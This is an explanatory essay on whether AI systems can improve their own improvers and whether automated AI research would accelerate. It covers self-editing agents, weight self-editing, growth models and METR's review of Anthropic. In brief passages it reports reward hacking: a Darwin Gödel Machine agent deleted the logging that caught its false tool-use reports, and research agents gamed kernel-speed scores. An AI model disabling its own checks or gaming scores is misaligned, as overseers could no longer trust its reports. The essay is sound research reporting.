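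Nobody has yet shown that a model can, without help, choose an important question in AI, work out how to answer it and produce a result that specialists accept. The failures so far do not show that this ability is out of reach, since several of them, such as forgetting the page limit or misjudging the time, look fixable with ordinary training. The unwillingness to start again may be harder to fix, because the training would require projects that last for days and a way to recognise when giving up was the right decision.

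## Can a coding agent improve the agent that does the improving?

A coding agent that edits its own harness may solve more tasks afterwards. But the gains build on each other only if the agent also gets better at producing the next version.

A self-improving system can change its harness, its weights or its *improver*. Most published systems change the harness and keep the language model inside it the same. Changing the weights normally means training the model. The improver is the process that produces the system's successor, including how it picks an earlier version to build on, what it tries and how it decides what to keep. The improver is often part of the harness, so a change to one can also be a change to the other.

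*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a *swap test*, an experiment that isolates the improver. Researchers give each improver, old and new, a copy of the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the resulting systems on new tasks. Suppose the old improver raises a system's score from 50 to 55 percent, and the new one then raises it from 55 to 58. The second gain is smaller but may have been harder to get, so these numbers don't show which improver is better. If the new one also started at 50 and reached 59, it would have done better in a fair comparison.

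### From proofs to tests

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the *Gödel machine*, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that finds improvements, but only after proving that the change would serve its goal. *The New AI* describes how the machine works on its task while a second program searches for proofs about the machine. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each instruction uses, the environment, the machine's initial software and its goal, such as maximizing the reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof requirement also applies to changes to the goal, so the machine could not adopt an easier goal unless doing so served the current one.

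Schmidhuber accepts in *Goedel Machines* that the machine will ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Under that rule, a modern agent would ignore nearly all improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test-running tool, which seems certain to help a coding agent but may confuse it if the tool was made for a different set-up. Later systems therefore try a change and measure the result.

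In an early example, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program that takes in another program and a way to score it, prompts GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one that scores highest. They then ran this improver on its own code, and scored each new improver by how well it improved programs for a test problem. The average score rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

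The researchers then gave the original improver and one of its successors the same starting programs for five new problems, and the successor did better on all five. Its programs scored 75.1 percent on one kind of logic puzzle, compared with 21.2 for the original's, and 22.1 compared with 20.6 on an assignment problem. The successor passed something close to a swap test. But both were improving programs that solve puzzles, and Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver can get better at improving such programs without getting better at improving itself.

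### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is designed to close this gap by making the two skills nearly the same. Its agents are coding agents, and changing an agent's code is also a coding task.

The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score highly and have produced few new versions. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new version joins the archive if it still works and can edit programs. The language model stays the same throughout, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the edits.

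After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The new features were sensible and familiar, such as a more precise editing tool and a step in which a model chooses the best of several attempts. Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and compared the resulting versions on the task samples used in the search.

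| Version | SWE-bench, percent | Polyglot, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The system made most of its gains even when the starting agent made every edit, with 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Letting the improver change added the rest, which is some evidence that it got better at improving agents. But the two improvers were working on different agents by then, and the evolved agents' code may have been easier to edit. Luck also played a part in the gains. The best Polyglot agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both.

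The effect was smaller in a newer system described in *SelfSearch* (2026), where keeping the improver fixed lowered the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with one model and 2.9 with another. Other researchers have tried to select for good improvers directly. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of its own score.

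The best evidence that agents can become better at improving agents comes from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which agents could rewrite the instructions and code that guide their self-improvement. Agents that had evolved while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were then good at producing agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all the benefit came from the transferred improver, not from the part that had done the earlier tasks. The improver had added a lasting memory and a record of each version's performance, which would help with almost any task. The paper does not claim self-accelerating improvement.

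The original Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a clear case of reward hacking. In a side experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop reporting results from tools they had never used. One agent removed the logging that detected these false reports.

### AIDE²

In September 2026, the company Weco AI tried self-improvement on agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which has two loops.

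In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and tries to raise its score. The task may be to train a model, find a better method for a hard programming contest puzzle, or improve another agent's harness. The agent has a fixed sum of money per task for the model's tokens and computing time, and it submits one solution at the end. While it works, it sees only a public score. Its grade is the average of private scores, measured on data it never sees.

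In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The new version attempts all the tasks and replaces the old one if its grade is higher. The research agent cannot tune its solutions to the private scores because it never sees them. Every version has the same budget, so a higher grade has to come from spending it better.

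During an eight-day run without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven set a new best grade. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs made progress, with two and four accepted changes.

The final version, AIDE₈₅, divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits or aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it continues its best solution with a different strategy, which helps when progress stalls. It also gives the model a short summary of past attempts, whereas the original sent the whole history each time. The summaries made typical prompts about 50 times shorter on two outside benchmarks, which left more money for further attempts.

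A higher grade is weak evidence by itself, because the system kept the highest of many noisy scores. AIDE₈₅ also included a patch for a faulty scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but it may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

Four benchmarks that were not used to choose the changes are a better test. They cover programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the original tasks. AIDE₈₅ matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. An earlier version, AIDE₄₇, did better than AIDE₈₅ on two of them, so the later changes did not improve results on every benchmark.

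Reward hacking fell too, although the grade did not measure it. The researchers asked agents to speed up kernels, then put them into real training code to see whether they were still faster. The starting agent hacked the score in 55 percent of 38 cases (about 21), AIDE₄₇ in 39 percent (about 15) and AIDE₈₅ in 32 percent (about 12). The human-built agent did so in about 15 cases, and the difference of three between it and AIDE₈₅ could easily be chance.

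People can read AIDE₈₅'s code and understand each mechanism in it, but the researchers do not know which parts make the agent work. One rule, meant to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, never changed the agent's choice on any of the outside tasks.

### Was the improved agent a better improver?

In the eight-day run, the human-built outer agent proposed all 99 changes to the research agent. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next change, but none of these versions proposed changes itself. The language models also stayed the same throughout, with Claude Opus 4.7 powering the outer agent and Gemini 3 Flash powering every version of the research agent.

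Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an *ignition test* to find out whether an improved agent would do better in the outer loop. They put AIDE₄₇ in charge of three new runs and the human-built agent in charge of three others. All six runs started from AIDE₄₇ as the research agent and lasted 50 steps.

The runs led by AIDE₄₇ reached an average grade of 0.780, and those led by the human-built agent reached 0.782. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, which could mean that AIDE₄₇ improves agents faster. The researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent led only three runs and the results varied widely between runs, so they say only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse.

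The human-built agent was also a strong baseline. None of the six runs used the original, stripped-down agent as the improver, so AIDE₄₇ may well be a better improver than that agent. That would still be progress, but it would not show that the loop can work without the human-built agent.

Another reason for caution is that Weco sells research agents and chose both the tasks and the human-built opponent. However, it published an inconclusive result on the most important question, and few others have run such a test. Chen and colleagues read 114 studies of self-improving systems and found 26 that claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four gave the old and new improvers the same starting point and budget.

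### A model that edits its own weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which a model changed its own weights. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a Python session in which it could read and overwrite them. It could also try practice mathematics problems with and without an edit, and inspect the numbers inside its network as it answered. The software blocked ordinary training, so every change had to come from code that the model wrote.

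In each of eight sessions, the model could test ideas in up to 20 batches. The software then used 256 reserved problems to check the edit the model selected, and the model chose whether to submit it. It submitted three edits in total, and the best raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent.

On many problems, the model worked out the right answer but failed to stop. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting, which affects how quickly a layer's memory fades, in each of 48 layers. More answers then finished before the limit. The edit is easy to read, and it does not seem to have taught the model any new mathematics.

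Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese-language survey, wrongly describes the result as eight consecutive rounds of improvement. Five sessions ended without an edit, and the three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. The 0.5-point gain could be chance. Every session started from the original weights, so accuracy rose over time only because each new edit replaced the last one and happened to be better. If the same sessions had run in reverse order, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8 to 61.3 and then 57.8 percent.

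The experiment therefore shows that a model can make a useful change to its own weights, but not that such changes build on each other. Fan and colleagues leave testing whether an edited model can edit itself again to future work. They also found that smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves, and conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. They base this conclusion on very few sessions, and when all the models had the same long answer limit, the largest one did not find a useful edit either, though it noticed this and withdrew.

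In a second task, the researchers damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with random numbers, and the original model had to repair it. The original found the right matrix and raised the copy's accuracy from 0 to 33 percent, compared with its own 58.5 percent. But it also changed 19 healthy matrices. With only its change to the damaged matrix, the copy would have reached 55 percent.

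### What checking costs

All these systems rely on tests to tell good changes from bad ones, and running the tests can take far more compute than making the changes. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this for agents that tried to improve while working through a series of tasks. They counted the tokens each method used on the tasks and on self-improvement, including those used on changes it later rejected.

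The paper compares three elaborate methods, which repeatedly test new skills or harnesses, with a very simple one. After every four tasks, the simple method looks at any failures and rewrites one page of notes, at most 2,048 tokens long. It never tests whether the notes help. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 89 command-line tasks. The last column covers all four combinations of two models and two sets of tasks.

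| Method | Tasks solved, percent | Total tokens, millions | Share of self-improvement tokens spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 69.7 | 186 | |
| Simple notes | 78.7 | 215 | None |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5 | 763 | 74.8 percent |
| RRSI | 74.2 | 606 | 93.6 percent |
| EvoSkill | 71.9 | 899 | 78.1 percent |

Across the four combinations, the notes matched or beat the elaborate methods while using 65.6 to 71.0 percent fewer tokens on average. On the terminal tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest old versions and 182 million to do the tasks themselves. A large share of tokens also went to changes that no later task used.

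The differences in accuracy are small. Meta-Harness solved only one task fewer than the notes, and the study used one ordering of the terminal tasks. A search that uses many tokens can also save tokens overall if the resulting agent does enough work. Meta-Harness used 578 million more tokens than the notes on self-improvement, but about 30 million fewer on the 89 tasks themselves. If it then stopped searching and kept saving tokens at the same rate, it would make up the difference after about 1,600 more tasks, which a popular coding agent handles very quickly.

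Spending the same resources on running the original agent may work as well as improving it. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatic changes to an agent's harness did not consistently beat giving the agent more computation for each task, when both approaches had the same feedback and total computation.

Testing less also saves time. According to Huxiu, a system called ELITE has an agent read the code of several edited versions and combine their best features, without running each version on tasks. It raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 85.6 percent in roughly a ninth of the time the Darwin Gödel Machine took to reach 86.7 percent. Researchers still had to test the final agent to know that it had improved.

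Checking whether an agent has become a better improver takes much more compute, because every trial is a complete self-improvement run. Weco's ignition test used six runs of 50 steps each, about three times as many steps in total as the eight-day run, and showed no clear difference between the two agents. To show that the gains compound, researchers would need a series of such tests in which each new improver beats the previous one by a growing margin.

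## Would automated AI research speed up or run down?

Nobody can run a swap test on a whole company. Anthropic, for example, can't repeat last year with an older model. People instead judge whether automated research would speed itself up by combining a simple growth model with what AI companies disclose about their pace. The growth model gives a clear condition for acceleration, but there isn't enough public data to tell whether any company meets it.

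### A model of research that feeds on itself

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much a company can do with a fixed number of chips. If S doubles, the same chips can train an equally good model in half the time. Let R be the research input, the amount of useful work that goes into improving the software. The growth rate of S is then

growth rate = S^(−b) × R^a

The number a measures how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1, because added researchers duplicate some of one another's work and compete for the same chips. The number b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

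When people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does all of it on fixed hardware, R grows in proportion to S, because better software gives the company more or better researchers on the same chips. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate = S^(a − b)

Progress accelerates if a is larger than b, slows if a is smaller, and stays steady if they are equal. Each doubling of S takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

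| | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = 0.6, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7 percent less time | 15 percent more time |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings | 3.7 years | 10 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better and would take five years at a constant pace. So full automation could produce a slowdown, and even an accelerating loop might not feel like an explosion for years. If the left-hand case continued forever, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 7.5 years in the model, but real software would reach some limit first.

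Researchers can estimate the ratio a/b from the years when people did the research. If growth was steady, a/b was the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the research input. For example, if software doubled every year while research input doubled every 18 months, a/b was 1.5. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The ratios for the two cases in the table, 1.2 and 0.75, are both well inside that range.

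Even the growth of S is uncertain. By one measure, the computing needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the source of the figure of 700, uses a fuller version of the model that separates the efficiency of the software from the capabilities of the AI it produces. In this version, a 1 percent improvement in efficiency affects the rate of further discovery both directly and through more capable AI researchers. If the two effects together raise that rate by more than 1 percent, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips. In the simple model, the direct effect is 1 − b and the effect through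 AI researchers is a, so they add up to more than 1 exactly when a is larger than b.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to accelerate by itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, gains of 15 percent would make research about four times as productive, compared with 2.4 times for gains of 9 percent.

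By this estimate, the loop was too weak in September 2026 to sustain an acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues found ample evidence that the effect was getting stronger, and they do not rule out that the loop could cross the threshold soon. They ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

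### What could slow the loop

Critics doubt that research input would really grow in proportion to S. Someone has to test ideas, and tests need chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where compute means the chips available for research. Ten times as much labour on the same chips then gives only about 3.5 times as much progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that making researchers four times as fast would make overall AI progress only 1.75 times as fast.

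This formula may still overstate the contribution of labour, because it lets enough thinking make up for any shortage of chips. If an idea can only be tested in a large training run, no amount of thinking replaces that run. On the other hand, better algorithms reduce the compute that many experiments need, and an agent that predicts results well can skip the ones that are likely to fail.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, offered evidence for both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 100,000 chips could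 perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Progress therefore doesn't seem to depend on ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as critics who worry about experiments would expect.

Ideas also get harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to maintain steady growth. AI is not obviously exempt, though a new approach can make a new set of easy improvements possible, as the transformer did.

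The simplest bottleneck is any step that AI can't do. Suppose coding is half of a researcher's work. If AI makes coding instantaneous and changes nothing else, a project that took ten weeks still takes five, so research at most doubles in speed. Making 90 percent of the work instantaneous allows a tenfold speed-up, and 99 percent allows a hundredfold one. A few slow steps, such as waiting for a training run or deciding what to study, can cancel most of the benefit of very fast agents.

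Some of each gain also gets lost on the way to the next model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares what survives with the growing difficulty of research:

reproduction number = gain in research productivity × share that survives ÷ increase in difficulty

A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if the reproduction number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1. Suppose an improvement could make research 10 percent more productive, but only 60 percent of that benefit survives testing and training, and further progress gets 8 percent harder. Productivity then rises 6 percent while difficulty rises 8 percent, so the reproduction number is 6/8, or 0.75. If the company got better at checking and using its agents' work, so that 90 percent of the benefit survived, the number would rise to 9/8 without a smarter model.

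In Burtsev's model, extra chips or staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop is self-amplifying, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may look ordinary. The time needed to build a new model also limits how fast the loop can amplify gains. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many experiments the company runs. If research then gets harder faster than the feedback strengthens, the reproduction number drops below 1 and the amplification ends.

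Companies can also amplify one another's gains. If two companies each have a number of 0.7 alone, and each passes on enough ideas to add 0.4 to the other's, their combined number is 1.1.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The multiple had been 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. Merging eight times as much code doesn't mean doing research eight times as fast, but Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that the figure is more informative than one might expect.

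Kwa (2026) also assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could never more than double, because even instant coding would free only the half of their time that researchers had spent on it. An eightfold rise therefore means either that researchers can substitute extra code for some other work, or that much of the new code is worth little.

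In Kwa's simplest model, research output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or 2.8, times as much research, even if AI helps only with coding. The result hardly changes if code is a poorer substitute for other work. In one such case, AI makes coding 23 times as fast and researchers cut their coding time from 50 to 17 percent of the total, so they still produce eight times as much code, and research goes about 2.7 times as fast.

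This calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 lowers it to 4.4-fold, and the research speed-up to about 2.1. Agents also make it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought the real increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5-fold, which would lower the speed-up to about 1.6.

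Kwa concluded that coding agents alone probably more than double the speed of a researcher at Anthropic, and his central estimate was about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree. Under Greenblatt's formula, even if researchers worked 2.8 times as fast, their research would go only 1.8 times as fast because chips are limited. Anthropic had written in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace.

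### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To measure that pace, about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself.

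The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method estimates the difficulty of hundreds of benchmarks and the ability of about 300 models on one scale, so not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. METR then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year before and 19 points a year after, the acceleration would be 1.9-fold.

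The figures below come from METR, Mowshowitz and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the latest internal models | About 1.7 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
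| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure is lower with other developers' models. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. A steeper line means faster progress only if a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point lower down. METR notes that the newest models are close to the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

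METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

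Readers cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said this information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

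METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, during the same weeks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. A company in that position might want to look fast to investors and careful to the public.

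Anthropic's published account was the more modest one. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

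### AI's share of the acceleration

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on individual researchers, and Cotra (2026) works out how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the removed evidence.

1. Better algorithms and larger training runs both improve models. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than a factor of 2, perhaps by 2.5 to 3.
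2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing for experiments has not grown faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra allows for a speed-up of 2 to 3, which requires 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is about tenfold.

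Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of roughly twelvefold.

Such reports have been wrong before. According to METR (2026), experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when using early-2025 AI tools, even though they believed the tools made them about 20 percent faster. METR thinks developers gain from newer tools, but its follow-up gave only weak evidence of how much, partly because the pay was lower and fewer developers took part on the same terms. In May, METR (2026) also concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

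Cotra's second step is the most open to challenge, because Anthropic may have increased its research computing along with its labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it would have had good reason to, because more chips become worth buying once AI multiplies the number of ideas a researcher can test. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but running experiments is a separate use of chips.

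If labour and research compute both grow by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula attributes 55 percent of the resulting speedup to labour and 45 percent to compute. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to chips. Growth in compute also greatly reduces the labour that Cotra's argument requires. To make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, a company would need 6.25 times the labour if its compute stayed on the old path, but only 2.5 times the labour if its compute were also 2.5 times as large.

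The split depends on how easily Anthropic could get more chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that AI would still deserve the full 80 percent if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. It also quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

The condition for a self-sustaining loop assumes fixed hardware. If a large part of the acceleration came from added chips, it would weaken once the company ran short of money, power or chips to add. In explaining the past year's acceleration, though, it may be fair to credit AI for the added chips too, since it made them worth buying.

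The assessment therefore gives good reason to think that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and some reason to think that AI is a major cause. It does not show that each gain makes the next one easier. A company that switched from hand-written code to capable agents would speed up even if the agents never raised its pace again. To distinguish a one-time speedup from gains that build on each other, METR would have to see the pace rise again as the agents improve, without a matching increase in chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this in the following year, Lorica notes, but Anthropic removed the details along with other evidence.

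### What the newest models can do

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, measures public models rather than the pace of one company. It extends METR's *time horizon*, an estimate of the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In the earlier version, that length doubled every four months.

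METR's time horizon update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

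A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but research does not necessarily go eight times as fast. An agent that can finish a two-week task saves a researcher two weeks only if somebody needed the task done and can trust the result. The weak results on judgement matter for the growth model because they suggest that some steps still have to wait for people.

OpenAI's public measurements have a similar limit. Its self-improvement index and its estimate of the length of research tasks its agents can handle both measure how well agents do research tasks, but not how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result. METR tried to estimate that speedup for Anthropic's models.

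### Forecasts

METR's assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Several forecasters changed their predicted dates within days.

On November 10, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast is subject to much of the uncertainty about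 chips and benchmarks.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's advance in mathematics. This reasoning does not depend on Anthropic's figures, but it relies on the assumption that success with proofs will carry over to research where no checker can confirm the answer.

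Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that the hardest steps will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones were.

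Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Cunningham and colleagues cite his earlier work among the reasons to think a lack of good data, which faster coding would not fix, could hold back AI's capabilities.

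The forecasters disagree less than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests, because their forecasts refer to different events. A company could automate AI research years before AI could do every other job. But Erdil's 20 percent and the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent concern similar levels of ability, and the difference between them is large. That difference probably depends on whether the doubling at Anthropic is the first in a series or a single increase.

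### Fast progress without baffling discoveries

Automated AI research could move quickly using only improvements that any engineer can follow. Seventy compounding gains of 1 percent double a system's performance, and they might come from better kernels, cleaner data or bug fixes. If agents found such gains ten times as fast as people do, progress would speed up greatly. Even AIDE², the system that rewrote its own research agent, improved through mechanisms that people could read.

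The public evidence about Anthropic fits this picture better than it fits a series of baffling breakthroughs. The company's researchers describe trying many more ideas at once, and METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions alone. But Anthropic removed the estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders cannot see which changes produced the gains or how well anyone understands them. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress does not settle this, because an important algorithm can still be as easy to read as Lion.

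Faster research adds to the backlog of unread and unexplained results, because if the number of changes doubles and the team stays the same size, the team has half as much time to follow each one.
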